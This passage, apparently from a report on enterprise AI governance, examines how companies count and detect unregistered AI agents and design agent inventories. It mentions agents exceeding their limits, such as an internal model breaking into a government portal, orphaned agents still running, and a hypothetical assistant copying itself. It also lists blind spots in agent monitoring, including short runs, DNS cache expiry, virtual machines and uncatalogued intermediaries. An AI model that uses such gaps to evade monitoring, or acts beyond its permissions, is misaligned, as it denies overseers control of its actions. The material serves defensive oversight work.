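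An agent can also drop out of the inventory after it is registered. Suppose an analyst at the retailer registers an agent that chases suppliers about late deliveries, then leaves the company. IT closes her account and deletes the inventory entries under her name, but the agent has its own access key and keeps sending emails. Simko (2026), writing in *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* for Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, warns that agents can outlast their projects and keep their permissions. Token also paid for the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a survey of 418 IT and security professionals. Only 21% reported a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that their organisation fully retired agents it no longer needed.

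Finally, people may leave an agent off the list because they regard it as an experiment. A developer at the retailer might try out a pricing agent for two weeks and connect it to the live price database because the test copy is out of date. Experiments are common, and they can do as much damage as products. The agent that broke into the Medicare statistics portal, for example, was an internal OpenAI model. *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey paid for by the identity software company Strata, found that 40% of organisations had agents in production. Another 31% were running pilots or tests, and would have empty inventories if they listed only production agents.

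### A model of how the number grows

Canale and Soulis argue that agents could make unapproved technology accumulate much faster than before. Their model counts artifacts, by which they mean the scripts, automations, MCP servers and other things that agents leave behind without anyone's approval. Some artifacts are agents themselves, but many are not. The model uses these terms:

- *X* is the number of artifacts in a given month, and *A* is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent.
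- *ρ* (rho) is the number of artifacts that each of those employees creates in a month with an agent's help.
- *δ* (delta) is the share of artifacts that the organisation retires each month, either because it finds and removes them or because people abandon them.
- *φ* (phi) is the share of artifacts that are themselves agentic.
- *σ* (sigma) is the number of new artifacts that each agentic artifact creates in a month without a person's involvement.

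The number of artifacts in the following month is:

(1 − δ + σφ) × X + ρ × A

Suppose the retailer has 100 artifacts and retires 5% of them a month (δ = 0.05). Twenty are agentic (φ = 0.2) and each creates a new artifact every two months (σ = 0.5), so they add ten in the first month (σφ = 0.10). The retailer ends that month with 105 artifacts, not counting any its employees add. At that rate the number doubles about every 14 months. Whenever σφ is greater than δ, the number grows exponentially, however few employees there are.

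If the retailer instead retires 15% of its artifacts a month, it retires 15 for every ten that other artifacts create. The total levels off when this net loss equals the number employees add, at ρA / (δ − σφ). With ρ = 0.5 and every employee using an agent, that is 0.5 / 0.05, or ten artifacts per employee.

The table shows the number of artifacts per employee for several retirement rates. It assumes that ρ = 0.5 and σφ = 0.10, and that everybody starts using agents at once. (Canale and Soulis have adoption rise gradually, which delays the growth but leads to the same final levels.)

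| Retired each month | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.0 | 22.3 | 47.9 | No limit |
| 10% | 6.0 | 12.0 | 18.0 | No limit |
| 15% | 4.6 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 10 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5 |

Canale and Soulis chose these parameters to illustrate how the model behaves, and they do not claim that any organisation is above the threshold. They know of no measurement of σ. Their nearest evidence is a study of agents' tools, which found that tools that change something, rather than only read it, rose from 27% to 65% of use in little more than a year. This shows that agents are acting more often, but not that the things they make go on to make others.

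The uncertainty matters most near the threshold. If 15% of artifacts are retired each month, increasing σφ from 0.10 to 0.14 would raise the final level from 10 artifacts per employee to 50, and increasing it to 0.16 would remove the limit. The model is linear, so exponential growth continues forever once it starts. In a real company, budgets and the supply of useful tasks would eventually slow it, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge.

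A less dramatic conclusion holds even if no artifact ever creates another (σ = 0). If each employee makes 0.5 artifacts a month and 5% of artifacts are retired each month, the total settles at 0.5 / 0.05, or ten per employee. With the parameters Canale and Soulis use for older shadow IT, which employees acquired instead of building, the total is one per employee. The tenfold increase comes entirely from how easily people can make things with agents. This part of the argument is better supported, although the figure of 0.5 artifacts a month is only an assumption.

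The model's treatment of abandonment may also be too optimistic. A script that employees start by hand does no further harm once they stop using it. But the departed analyst's agent runs on a schedule, so it will keep running after everyone has forgotten it, and counting it as retired would overstate δ.

A company can't deliberately retire an artifact it hasn't found, so the model gives some support for keeping an inventory. Other measures in the model work without one. Offering employees good approved agents reduces A, and restricting what any program on a laptop can do reduces ρ and σ, even for agents that nobody has found.

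### One company's 18,000 agents

Columbus (2026), in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*, reports that a Fortune 500 customer of CrowdStrike turned on agent discovery in August 2026. On the first day, the software found 18,000 agents active on the company's devices, including copies of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Kiro. The company had approved 300. CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, opened his September keynote with these figures, then introduced Falcon Guardian, the product that counts the agents.

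Taken at face value, the figures mean the company had approved fewer than 2% of its agents, but CrowdStrike would not tell Columbus how many of the other 17,700 were shadow AI. Columbus doesn't name the customer or give its number of employees, so outsiders can't check the count or calculate the number of agents per employee.

The two figures may not count the same thing. Microsoft's similar discovery product defines an agent as a combination of a user, a device and a type of agent, according to Canale and Soulis. By that definition, 6,000 developers who each run the same three coding tools on one device account for 18,000 agents. If their employer approves tools by name, a list of three entries could cover all 18,000. CrowdStrike may count differently, but much of the gap could come from comparing installations with approvals.

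The meaning of "active" is also unclear. CrowdStrike (2026) advertises an inventory of "every running and dormant agent", whereas Columbus describes all 18,000 as active. Even a running program may not be in use. When Canale and Soulis scanned a workstation with their own detector, two of the active findings were background services from Claude Desktop and the Codex application. Both run whether or not anybody opens the application. Canale and Soulis recommend counting such services separately.

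CrowdStrike's other published figure is hard to reconcile with this one. In an investor briefing, the company cited unidentified outside research for a figure of roughly 90 agents per employee. At that ratio, a company with 18,000 agents would have 200 employees, and few Fortune 500 companies are that small. Either the research defined agents much more broadly, the customer was far from typical, or the scan missed most of the customer's agents.

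CrowdStrike benefits from a high count of unregistered agents. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026) explains that Guardian can block every agent that isn't on a customer's approved list, so customers have more reason to buy it when a scan finds more unlisted agents. CrowdStrike also benefits from a loose definition of shadow AI. BizTech's *CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026) quotes the chief executive, George Kurtz, as saying that Guardian maps a customer's "entire AI agent fleet, known as shadow AI", a usage that covers even the 300 approved agents.

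Still, the count is of software on real machines, so it is better evidence than an opinion. Even if nine in ten of the 18,000 were duplicates, idle services or copies of approved tools, the remaining 1,800 would be six times the number the company had approved. The count makes it plausible that a large company can be unaware of many agents, but it can't show how common that is, because CrowdStrike presumably chose the customer for its striking result.

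Snyk's claim that companies see only a third of their AI depends even more on the definition. Snyk's *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026) draws on more than 3,000 business accounts. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) explains that Snyk compared the models in these companies' software with all the AI components around them, such as tools, datasets and MCP servers. Snyk's *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), an earlier volume of the same research, found 0.24 models and 0.68 AI components per code repository, or nearly three components for each model. By this measure, a company with a perfect list of its models would see about a third of its AI. Canale and Soulis cite the claim as evidence that most unapproved artifacts go unfound, but it doesn't measure how many agents a company has missed.

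### What the surveys asked

The survey that Token paid for also found that 82% of organisations had, in the past year, discovered at least one AI agent or workflow that security or IT staff did not previously know about. In the headline of its press release, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported this as 82% of organisations having unknown agents. But the 82% includes any company that found an agent and registered it, even if it has no unknown agents today. Some of the workflows may not be agents, since an automation can follow fixed steps without a language model choosing them.

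Respondents can't report agents they don't know about. Suppose one company has 500 unregistered agents and never looks for them, while another has five, searches every week and has found one. Asked whether they have discovered any, the first truthfully answers no and the second answers yes. If companies searched harder, the 82% figure would probably rise even if the number of unregistered agents fell. The other 18% may have no unknown agents, or they may not have looked.

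In the same survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident in their organisation's visibility of its agents. This is compatible with the 82%, though the Alliance regards the two as contradictory. At least half of the respondents must have given both answers, but a security team that searches every week will keep finding new agents and also has better grounds for confidence than a team that never searches. The 41% of respondents who made such discoveries more than once are somewhat stronger evidence against that confidence, though new agents may have appeared between discoveries. A proper test would compare each company's estimate of its number of agents with the results of a subsequent search.

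The survey is more informative about where unknown agents turn up. Respondents most often named internal automation and scripting environments (51%), followed by platforms for building on language models (47%). Online software with built-in automation was named by 40%, as were workflows created by developers. These answers fit the routes through home-made scripts and agents inside purchased products, but they again cover only agents that somebody found.

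*The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports a survey, paid for by Strata, of 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. About half said their organisation had a registry of its agents. In 21% of cases the registry updated in real time, and in 32% it did not. Another 32% planned to build one within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. Only 40% of organisations had agents in production, so some of those without a registry may have had few agents to list.

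A real-time registry can still be incomplete. 42% of organisations named an identity provider, the system that manages logins, as a place where they kept their registries. A registry there can list agents that have their own accounts, but it could easily miss the invoice script, which runs under an employee's account.

In the Strata survey, 58% of organisations estimated that they had between 1 and 100 agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) acknowledges that the estimates reflect confusion about what counts as an autonomous agent. In a third survey of 445 professionals in late 2025, reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 54% reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. That range does not distinguish organisations with one such agent from those with 100. Unless respondents were guessing, they were also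 counting agents they already knew about.

The companies that paid for these surveys all sell related products. Token sells agent discovery, Strata sells identity management for agents, and Zenity, which paid for the third survey, sells agent security. Each company helped write its questionnaire, and the Cloud Security Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. This arrangement predates AI agents. The Alliance once surveyed more than 200 professionals about shadow IT for Skyhigh Networks, which sold software that showed what cloud services employees used.

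Sponsorship can influence which questions a survey asks, though it doesn't make the answers false. A question about any discovery in the past year will usually produce a higher figure than one about agents that are unregistered now. After citing the 82% figure, Simko's article describes how Token finds agents automatically.

### Independent evidence

There appears to be no independent count of unregistered agents across companies. Canale and Soulis cite a related academic study of 128,018 GitHub projects, which estimated that between 22% and 29% used coding agents. The study shows that such agents are common, but it can't show whether developers' employers had listed them.

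Surveying employees avoids part of the difficulty with surveying IT departments, because employees know more about what they use. In a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, also cited by Canale and Soulis, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and about 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. The study had 48,000 respondents and no obvious connection to the sale of agent discovery software. But it covered AI of every kind, so the 44% includes people who broke a policy without running an agent, for example by pasting a contract into a chatbot.

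Research on older forms of shadow IT gives another reason to suspect that companies undercount their agents. A 2019 review of 107 studies concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much shadow IT their companies have. The review predates the current generation of agents, so it can't be used to estimate how many go uncounted.

Canale and Soulis propose a field study to estimate how common unapproved agents are and what share of them are home-made. After informing and consulting the workforce, they would run their detector silently on a group of employees' computers for a few weeks and report only totals for each tool. The study would miss agents on personal devices and those that run entirely in a supplier's cloud, so its total would probably be too low.

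## How unregistered agents are found

Scanning employees' computers, as Canale and Soulis propose for their field study, is one of several ways to find unregistered agents. Each method relies on a particular kind of trace and misses agents that don't leave it.

### Asking owners and platforms

The simplest method is to ask. The retailer could send every department a short form asking which agents it uses, what each one is for and who is responsible for it. Purpose and responsibility are hard to work out from technical traces. The form would miss agents that their owners have forgotten, don't know about or would rather not mention. Its wording also matters, because the employee in accounts would probably answer no to "Do you run any AI agents?" but might answer yes to "Do you use any script that sends text to an AI service?"

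Platforms for building agents also keep their own lists. Copilot Studio, for example, is a Microsoft product that a company's staff can use to build agents. According to Microsoft's *Discover and protect your Copilot Studio AI Agents (Preview)*, its Defender security software detects every custom agent a customer builds there. Such a list should be close to complete for its own platform, since the platform has to store an agent's settings to run it. But it leaves out agents built elsewhere. Microsoft therefore combines several lists in one inventory, which covers its own platforms, some other companies' clouds and agents found on employees' computers.

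### Credentials, network traffic and bills

Most agents need a key to use a model and permission to reach the data they work on. Security staff can list the company's keys, accounts and access grants and look for any not tied to a registered agent. At the retailer, this could expose the departed analyst's agent, which still has its own key. The invoice script would be harder to find this way because it opens files with the employee's own login. An agent that uses a model on the employee's laptop may not need a key.

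Access records also show how much damage an agent could do. Microsoft publishes ready-made searches that link an agent to its computer, then to the people with credentials on that computer, and then to the resources those people can reach. The agent might be able to reach those resources too, but the searches don't show what it has done.

Network logs record which outside services a company's computers contact. The State University of New York's *AI Usage Discovery Process with Cloudflare ZTNA and CrowdStrike Exposure Management* (2026) describes one way to use them. Staff filter a dashboard for AI services and MCP servers, then check who used them and how much data went in each direction. The dashboard covers the last 24 hours by default, so staff who check on a Thursday would miss a script that runs every Monday unless they chose a longer period.

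Network logs, like a model gateway, can't always tell agents apart, and they miss models that run on the laptop itself. Canale and Soulis add that the logs omit laptops outside the company network unless those laptops run software that sends their traffic through a company-controlled service, and that newer encryption can hide the name of the service a laptop is connecting to. Many network tools also match traffic against a catalogue, so they can't recognise a service that isn't listed. Microsoft's catalogue has more than 31,000 applications.

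Bills can reveal agents that the other records miss. An unexplained rise in the retailer's bill from its model supplier might come from the invoice script, and an expense claim might show that an employee bought a subscription. But bills arrive late and rarely identify a program. They also don't show free services, local models or agents included in a software supplier's normal price.

### Cloud settings and telemetry

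A company can also search the settings of its cloud accounts. Palo Alto Networks' *Agent Discovery* describes a product that searches for agents built with the simple tools in Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. The settings show each agent's name, its model, the information it can consult and the tools it can use. The product also reads activity logs for agents on Amazon's Bedrock service, but for agents on Microsoft's Azure it reads only the settings, which can't show whether an agent is doing anything. It searches only the accounts connected to it, so it would miss an agent in an account that a developer had opened with a personal credit card.

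Products also count agents differently. Palo Alto Networks treats every saved version of a Bedrock agent as a separate item, whereas Microsoft counts Claude Code as one agent even if the same person runs it in 15 project folders on one computer. Adding the two products' totals would give a meaningless number.

Telemetry is the data that software sends out about its own operation. Developers often connect AI applications to a service such as LangSmith or Datadog, which records every call to a model, to help them find errors. In *AI Trust OS*, Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026) propose using this telemetry to build an inventory. Their software regularly reads the records and compares the source of each one with the registry. If a source is missing, the software adds an entry marked as awaiting review and asks an administrator to assign an owner and a risk level.

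This is a good way to find agents whose developers connected them to a telemetry service but never registered them. An agent that sends no telemetry, such as the invoice script, never appears in the records, so Bandara and colleagues are wrong to claim that their approach "eliminates the category of unknown AI systems". Developers who set up telemetry are probably also more likely than average to register their agents, so the method may work least well on unregistered agents, which are the ones a company most needs it to find.

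Their test doesn't support the claim either. Bandara and colleagues ran the software once, in April 2026, on one company's accounts. It found one unregistered system, a custom classification model, but it did so by checking the settings of Bedrock, which had four active models, only three of them in the registry. They report no unregistered system from the 2,847 telemetry records they examined. They also had no independent list of the company's AI systems, so the test can't show how many the software missed.

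### Programs and files on computers

Software on an employee's computer can look for agents directly. Microsoft Defender does this for supported products, which Microsoft numbers at more than 20, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenClaw. For each agent, Defender records the user, the device, when it first detected the agent, any MCP servers in the agent's configuration, and whether the agent may approve its own actions. This feature only finds agents and doesn't raise alerts about them. A separate page for administrators, still in preview in August 2026, listed seven agents it could detect, and Microsoft (2026) offered to block only one of them, OpenClaw.

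A list of products can't include a script that an employee wrote last week. Canale and Soulis compared a product and a script by running two agents on one workstation. Claude Code left six kinds of traces: its program file, the commands it ran, its network connection, its installation records, its configuration folders and its usage history. A short home-made Python agent left two, a connection to a model and a command line it had opened. Both disappear when the script stops. Windows may keep a record that Python ran, but Python also runs a lot of software unrelated to AI.

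The table applies these methods to three of the retailer's unregistered agents. It assumes that the Belgian copy of the support agent runs in the retailer's main cloud account, that the invoice script uses a company key for its model, and that the email agent inside the customer database runs on the supplier's servers.

| Evidence | Belgian copy | Invoice script | Email agent in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
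| Owners' declarations | Probably | If the form mentions scripts | If the manager remembers turning it on |
| Platform lists and cloud settings | Yes | No | In the supplier's settings page |
| Keys and access grants | Yes | Its model key only | Probably not |
| Office network traffic | No | When the laptop is connected | No |
| Telemetry | If somebody connected it | No | No |
| Bills | As extra model use | As extra model use | If the supplier charges for it |
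| Scan of employees' computers | No | While it runs | No |

### Why behaviour alone can't identify an agent

Security software often recognises unknown malicious programs by what they do, and the same approach might work for home-made agents. An agent keeps a connection to an outside service and runs commands between messages, so a detector could flag any program that does both.

Canale and Soulis argue that this can't work reliably, because an agent can have a "behavioural twin". If somebody changed the invoice script to contact a public index of software packages instead of a language model, it could still open the same kind of connection at the same times and run the same commands. But it would no longer be an agent, because no model would be choosing its actions.

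The argument can be written more exactly. For a running program p, let β(p) be its behaviour, such as the programs it starts and the timing of its connections. Let ι(p) be its identities, such as the name of the product and the name of the service it contacts. Two programs a and b are behavioural twins if

β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b)

A detector that uses only behaviour can't distinguish between two programs that behave identically. If one is an agent and the other isn't, the detector either misses the agent or wrongly flags the other program.

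As Canale and Soulis acknowledge, this is trivially true, but it matters in practice because ordinary software can behave much like an agent. For example, when a developer installs a package with npm, a common JavaScript tool, npm downloads files over an encrypted connection and may run commands to set them up. A developer might do this several times a day.

The argument is weaker against detectors that examine behaviour in more detail. Language models usually stream their replies in small pieces, and an agent tends to run a command soon after a reply ends. An ordinary script may do neither. Canale and Soulis accept that a detector could use such clues, and they cite research in which software identified agents with considerable success from patterns in encrypted traffic. A behavioural detector still could not distinguish an agent from a script that behaves identically, but nobody knows how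 common such pairs are outside a test.

Identity isn't enough by itself either, because a chat program and an agent may contact the same model even though only the agent runs commands. Canale and Soulis therefore combine the two kinds of evidence.

### Adding the identity of the service

Agent Detector is a free, open-source Windows program. Once an hour, it reads information that Windows already keeps. Windows lists each open connection with the program that owns it and the numerical address at the other end, but not the name of the service. The detector can work out the name in two ways.

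Some providers, including Anthropic, publish addresses that only their own service uses. A connection to one of Anthropic's addresses is therefore good evidence that a program is contacting Claude. Many other providers use a content-delivery network, a shared system whose addresses also serve unrelated websites. For these, the detector checks the computer's DNS cache, a temporary record of the names that programs recently looked up and the addresses they received. If the cache links the address to OpenAI's service, for example, the program is probably contacting OpenAI.

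The detector compares the service a program contacts with a catalogue of 184 entries for model providers and related services. If it finds a match, it checks whether the program has started a command line or another program that can run code. A program that contacts a model and has started a command line counts as a probable agent. The detector separately looks for 39 known tools and for models running on the computer itself.

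The detector gives each finding a confidence level. It treats a connection to a shared address as weak evidence unless the program has also started a command line. This prevents many false alarms, but some agents edit files or control a browser without opening a command line, and the detector may rate them too low to report.

### How the detector performed

Canale and Soulis tested the detector on one Windows laptop, the first author's workstation. They wrote 12 synthetic agents, which contacted real services with invalid keys and ran harmless commands. The test also included three AI components that lacked the full abilities of an agent, such as an MCP server running alone, and nine harmless workloads to check for false alarms. Three of these workloads behaved like the agents, five were ordinary developers' tasks, and one was a script that had inherited a setting meant for AI software.

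They ran every program five times, for about half a minute each, and scanned it three times per run. They also tried three simpler detectors. The first looked for the names of known products. The second flagged any program that runs scripts if it had an encrypted web connection and had started a command line. The third applied the same rule to every program. A program counted as detected if a detector flagged it in most of the five runs.

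| Detector | Agents detected (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) | AI components flagged (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour of script-running programs | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Behaviour of all programs | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the npm installation. On the same laptop, the broader rule also flagged a code editor and the program that displays the Windows desktop. The list of product names matched none of the synthetic agents because none was a product. These results fit the twin argument, although Canale and Soulis built the twins and chose how many to include.

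Agent Detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs. When Canale and Soulis repeated the test with administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12. They had also corrected the detector after earlier versions failed on five of the test programs, so success on those five shows only that the corrections worked. Every scan took place within seconds of an agent starting, when its traces were easiest to find.

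The detector's evidence didn't always show that a program was an agent. It flagged one of the 12 only as a program in contact with a model, and it flagged a component with no tools the same way.

Above all, the test was very small. A detector that found all 12 agents might still miss about a quarter of similar ones. A detector that raised no false alarms on the nine harmless workloads could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 28%, at 95% confidence, and that figure assumes the workloads were a random sample of ordinary software, which they weren't. A company with thousands of computers would run far more varied programs. Canale and Soulis say the test shows where each kind of evidence fails but can't rank the detectors.

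### What the detector missed

Two further experiments showed how quickly the evidence can disappear. In the first, synthetic agents each kept one connection open to one of four providers that use shared addresses. Canale and Soulis ran the experiment three times, with the detector scanning every 15 seconds for six minutes. For three of the providers, the detector could identify the connection for two to five minutes, until the domain name expired from the DNS cache, although the agent was still connected. For OpenAI, whose cache entries last at most a minute, it identified the connection for 55 seconds in one run, ten seconds in another and not at all in the third.

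In the second experiment, an agent contacted Anthropic every ten seconds and closed the connection after five. Many real agents probably work more like this, since they don't hold a connection open all the time. The detector scanned at 40 random moments and reported the agent at 15 of them, or 38%. With so few scans, the true rate could be anywhere from 23% to 54%.

The detector missed three classes of agent completely. One agent reached its model through an intermediary absent from the catalogue, so the detector could not identify the intermediary as an AI service. Another ran for five seconds and ended before the scan. The third ran inside a Linux virtual machine on the laptop, and the detector missed it because Windows doesn't list the programs running there.

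### The chance of catching a short run

An hourly scan can miss even an agent that is easy to identify. If the invoice script runs for five minutes at a random time and is visible throughout, the chance that a scan happens during the run is 5/60, or about 8%.

A script that runs more often gives the scan more chances. If it runs 12 times at independent random times, the chance of catching at least one run is:

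1 − (1 − 5/60)^12 ≈ 65%

This holds only if the scan times are independent of the script's start times. If the script starts at ten past every hour and the scan takes place on the hour, the scan will miss all 12 runs and every later one. Something similar happened in the laptop test, where the scans and the intermittent agent's calls both followed regular schedules, and the detector missed the agent in all five runs with administrator rights. A company can avoid this by scanning at random times.

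An agent that is visible only part of the time is harder to catch. If a scan during a run detects the script 38% of the time, as in the second experiment, the chance of catching one five-minute run falls to about 3%, and of catching at least one of 12 to about 32%. The DNS limit can matter more. An agent might run all day on a single connection to a shared address, but if the name expires after five minutes and no program looks it up again, an hourly scan has about an 8% chance of identifying the connection.

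More frequent scans would catch more runs. Each scan took about 0.15 seconds on the test laptop and used about 0.4 seconds of processor time across several cores. Scanning every five minutes would therefore use about two minutes of processor time a day. It would catch every five-minute run that stayed visible, but would have less than a 2% chance of catching a five-second run.

### Recording events continuously

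The alternative is to record events as they happen. Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool, can log every program that starts, every network connection, and every domain name a program looks up. Security software could then search the log for any program that looked up a model provider's domain name and then started a command line. An agent that ran for only five seconds would leave both events in the log, and they would still be there after the name expired from the DNS cache.

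Stored events also let the retailer search past activity. If it learns in October that its catalogue was missing a model provider, it can search the events from July for programs that contacted that provider. An hourly scan that didn't recognise the provider in July would have saved nothing useful.

Continuous recording has its own gaps. It needs the same catalogue of services, so it can't identify an agent that contacts a service missing from the catalogue. Windows events don't cover what happens inside a virtual machine. They also provide little information about an agent that somebody installed and configured but hasn't yet used, which a scan could find from its files. Recording events from every computer produces a lot of data that the company has to store and protect. Canale and Soulis consider the two methods complementary, but they didn't test continuous recording, so the size of the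 improvement is unknown.

It would probably make sense for the retailer to scan every laptop but record events continuously only on computers that can reach the payment system. An agent that runs only briefly on one of those computers could do serious damage, and recording on fewer computers would keep the amount of data manageable.

### Employees' privacy

Searching for agents means observing the people who use them. Canale and Soulis designed their detector to collect little data. It doesn't read prompts, conversations or file contents, and if it finds a key for a model, it records that the key exists but not its value. Even so, hourly records of which agents are active gradually show when an employee works with them. The retailer would have to decide who may see these records and how long to keep them.

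Other methods can be more intrusive than they appear. Bandara and colleagues report that their software found 43 email addresses and 112 full names in the telemetry of two applications, although they also state that it took in no personal data during its test. The software probably could not have counted the names and addresses without reading the text that contained them.

In the European Union, a company needs a legal basis for this kind of monitoring. Canale and Soulis suggest the employer's legitimate interest in securing its systems. They reject consent, because employees can rarely refuse an employer freely. The company must also collect only the data it needs, inform its staff, and assess the effects on their privacy if the risks are likely to be high. French law also requires employers to tell staff about a monitoring tool before using it to collect personal information, and requires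 companies with at least 50 employees to consult the works council first. The details differ between countries, so a procedure acceptable in France might not be sufficient for the retailer's Belgian shop.

### Informing users or blocking agents

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it notifies the user but doesn't block the agent. The notice lists the agent, links to the company's AI policy and asks the user to confirm that they have read it. The notice reappears after every scan that still finds the agent. By contrast, under Microsoft's guidance for deploying discovery, which Canale and Soulis quote, "end users are not notified or affected".

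Canale and Soulis give three reasons for informing people instead of blocking their agents. A ban may push employees towards personal devices, where the company can see even less. Most employees mean well and may only need to learn that a policy exists. And companies already have other software that can block programs. The second reason is persuasive for people like the employee in accounts. The evidence that a ban would push employees towards personal devices is thin. It includes a mathematical model in which prohibition reduced risk very little, but no study of what employees did after a ban.

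A notice can't recover a folder that the script has already deleted. People may stop reading a message that repeats every hour, much as the testers of Anthropic's coding agent refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. People can also confirm the notice without reading the policy.

The choice should depend on what the agent can do. The retailer could reasonably block an unknown agent that can issue refunds until somebody examines it, and send a notice about one that tidies folders. The notice could include a short registration form, since the scan can identify the program and the user but not the agent's purpose.

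## What a complete inventory requires

If the employee in accounts fills in the registration form, the retailer's inventory gains an entry for the invoice script. The entry doesn't show whether the script is running this morning, which model it now uses, or whether it has started another agent. To find that out, the retailer needs several kinds of record, linked to each other.

### Definitions, versions, instances and sub-agents

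An agent's definition states its purpose and owner. A version specifies the model, instructions and tools that the agent uses at a particular time. Each instance, including each sub-agent, runs one version.

Suppose the retailer's IT department learns that version 14 of the support agent refunds some orders twice. IT released version 15 an hour ago, but conversations that began before then may still be running on version 14. A list of definitions has only one entry, "support agent", so it can't show how many of the sixty instances have the fault. With linked records, staff can look up every running instance of version 14 and stop it, along with any sub-agents it started.

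Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) compare such records with aircraft records in *IDs for AI Systems*. A tail number identifies one plane and leads to its maintenance history, while other documents apply to every plane of the same type. They propose a two-part identifier for AI systems, with one part shared by all instances of a system and the other unique to each instance. An instance of the support agent might have the identifier "support-v14:83021".

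Some cases need a rule for assigning identifiers. Chan and colleagues suggest changing the shared part whenever the underlying model changes. If a user reopens a saved conversation, the instance keeps its identifier. If a user asks for a second answer to the same question and continues from both answers, each branch gets its own identifier and a link to the common ancestor. A company could choose other rules, but without shared rules, two departments will count the same software differently.

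Later proposals also identify agents by instance. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) treats a unique instance identifier as the minimum content of an agent ID. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish otherwise identical agents and sub-agents, so that investigators can attribute each action to a specific one.

Numbering the instances doesn't settle how many agents there are. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection. The copies consult agents built on other companies' models, and the household's traffic ends up passing through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist by the time the FBI calls.

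Arbel and colleagues ask whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen. They distinguish "thin" identification, which ties each action to a responsible person, from "thick" identification, which picks out lasting entities with coherent goals so that the law can penalise the right one. For its inventory, a company mostly needs only thin identification. It can give each of the eighteen its own number and list the same owner for all of them without deciding whether they form a single agent.

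### What a record contains

The table shows a record for one instance of the Belgian copy of the support agent, after the retailer has finally registered it. The last column names the linked record that holds each entry.

| Field | Entry | Held in the record of the |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service, Belgium | Definition |
| Purpose | Answer questions about orders and issue refunds up to €50 | Definition |
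| Retirement date | 31 March 2027, unless the owner renews it | Definition |
| Model | Name and release of the language model | Version |
| Tools | Order search, refunds, email | Version |
| Reachable systems | Order database, payment system | Version |
| Credentials | Reference number of a key that expires after 15 minutes | Instance |
| Location | The retailer's main cloud account | Instance |
| Parent agent | None (a customer's message started it) | Instance |
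| Monitor connection | Monitor last received data at 10:41 | Instance |
| Last activity | Payment system logged a refund at 10:42 | Instance |

If this instance started a sub-agent to check whether a parcel had arrived, the sub-agent would have its own record, with this instance as its parent. The credentials field holds a reference number rather than the key itself, so that someone who can read the inventory can't get the key from it and use it.

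The last two fields are most useful when they come from different systems. If the payment system logged a refund at 10:42 but the monitor last received data at 9:15, the monitor has probably lost its connection to the agent.

People have to supply the owner and the purpose, but software should fill in nearly everything else. The Belgian copy handles 200 conversations a week, which means more than 10,000 instance records a year. Oswal and Cadeddu recommend storing an identity only where it adds information and otherwise deriving it from other records. An instance's record can therefore be very short, with a link to the version that specifies its tools and model.

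Agent Axiom's *Agent Inventory, Registry, and Sprawl Control* (2026), a chapter of an online book for practitioners, recommends that an inventory also name the people responsible for runs that are waiting for approval or continuing in the background. It also recommends keeping both an inventory of everything that exists and a stricter registry of the agents that the organisation has approved and governs. A single list with a status field could do both jobs. It would also avoid a problem Agent Axiom describes, in which several registries stop matching and the security and platform teams know about different sets of agents.

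### From registration to retirement

Agent Axiom suggests seven states for an agent (proposed, development, pilot, production, restricted, deprecated and retired) because a choice between active and inactive can't show, for instance, that an agent shouldn't yet have full access. In January, an analyst registers a proposal for the agent that chases the retailer's suppliers about late deliveries. IT tests it, lets it email five suppliers as a pilot, and moves it to production in March.

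Software can handle part of the registration. *MAGIQ* (2026), a design for secure communication between agents, has the user submit the agent's name, device and network address. The provider checks that the identifier and address are unique, verifies the certificate and signatures, and signs the entry. These checks establish whose agent it is and which device it belongs to, but a person still has to decide whether the retailer wants an agent that emails its suppliers.

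In June, IT replaces the agent's language model and creates a new version record. The new record is easy to forget because the agent keeps its name and does the same job. Chan and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which as of April 2024 had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, the document that describes the model's tests and risks.

When the analyst leaves in September, somebody has to take over the agent that day, or IT should restrict it until somebody does. Organisations struggle to do this even with laptops. NARA OIG's *Evaluation of NARA's Information Technology Inventory* (2026), an internal watchdog's review of the US National Archives, found thousands of inventory records without an asset tag, a user or a location. The system still listed former employees as holding equipment.

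In December, the retailer no longer needs the agent. IT stops its schedule, revokes its key, and watches for a month for attempts to use it. Then IT marks the entry as retired but keeps it, because reviewers looking back may need to know which agents could email suppliers in July.

Even a large organisation with a formal procedure can fail to revoke access. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes an audit of the US tax agency, the IRS, by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). Between February and July 2025, 52 people who had been using their own devices for work under an official programme left the IRS. The IRS did not remove 23 of them (44%) from the programme until October, a day after TIGTA raised the problem.

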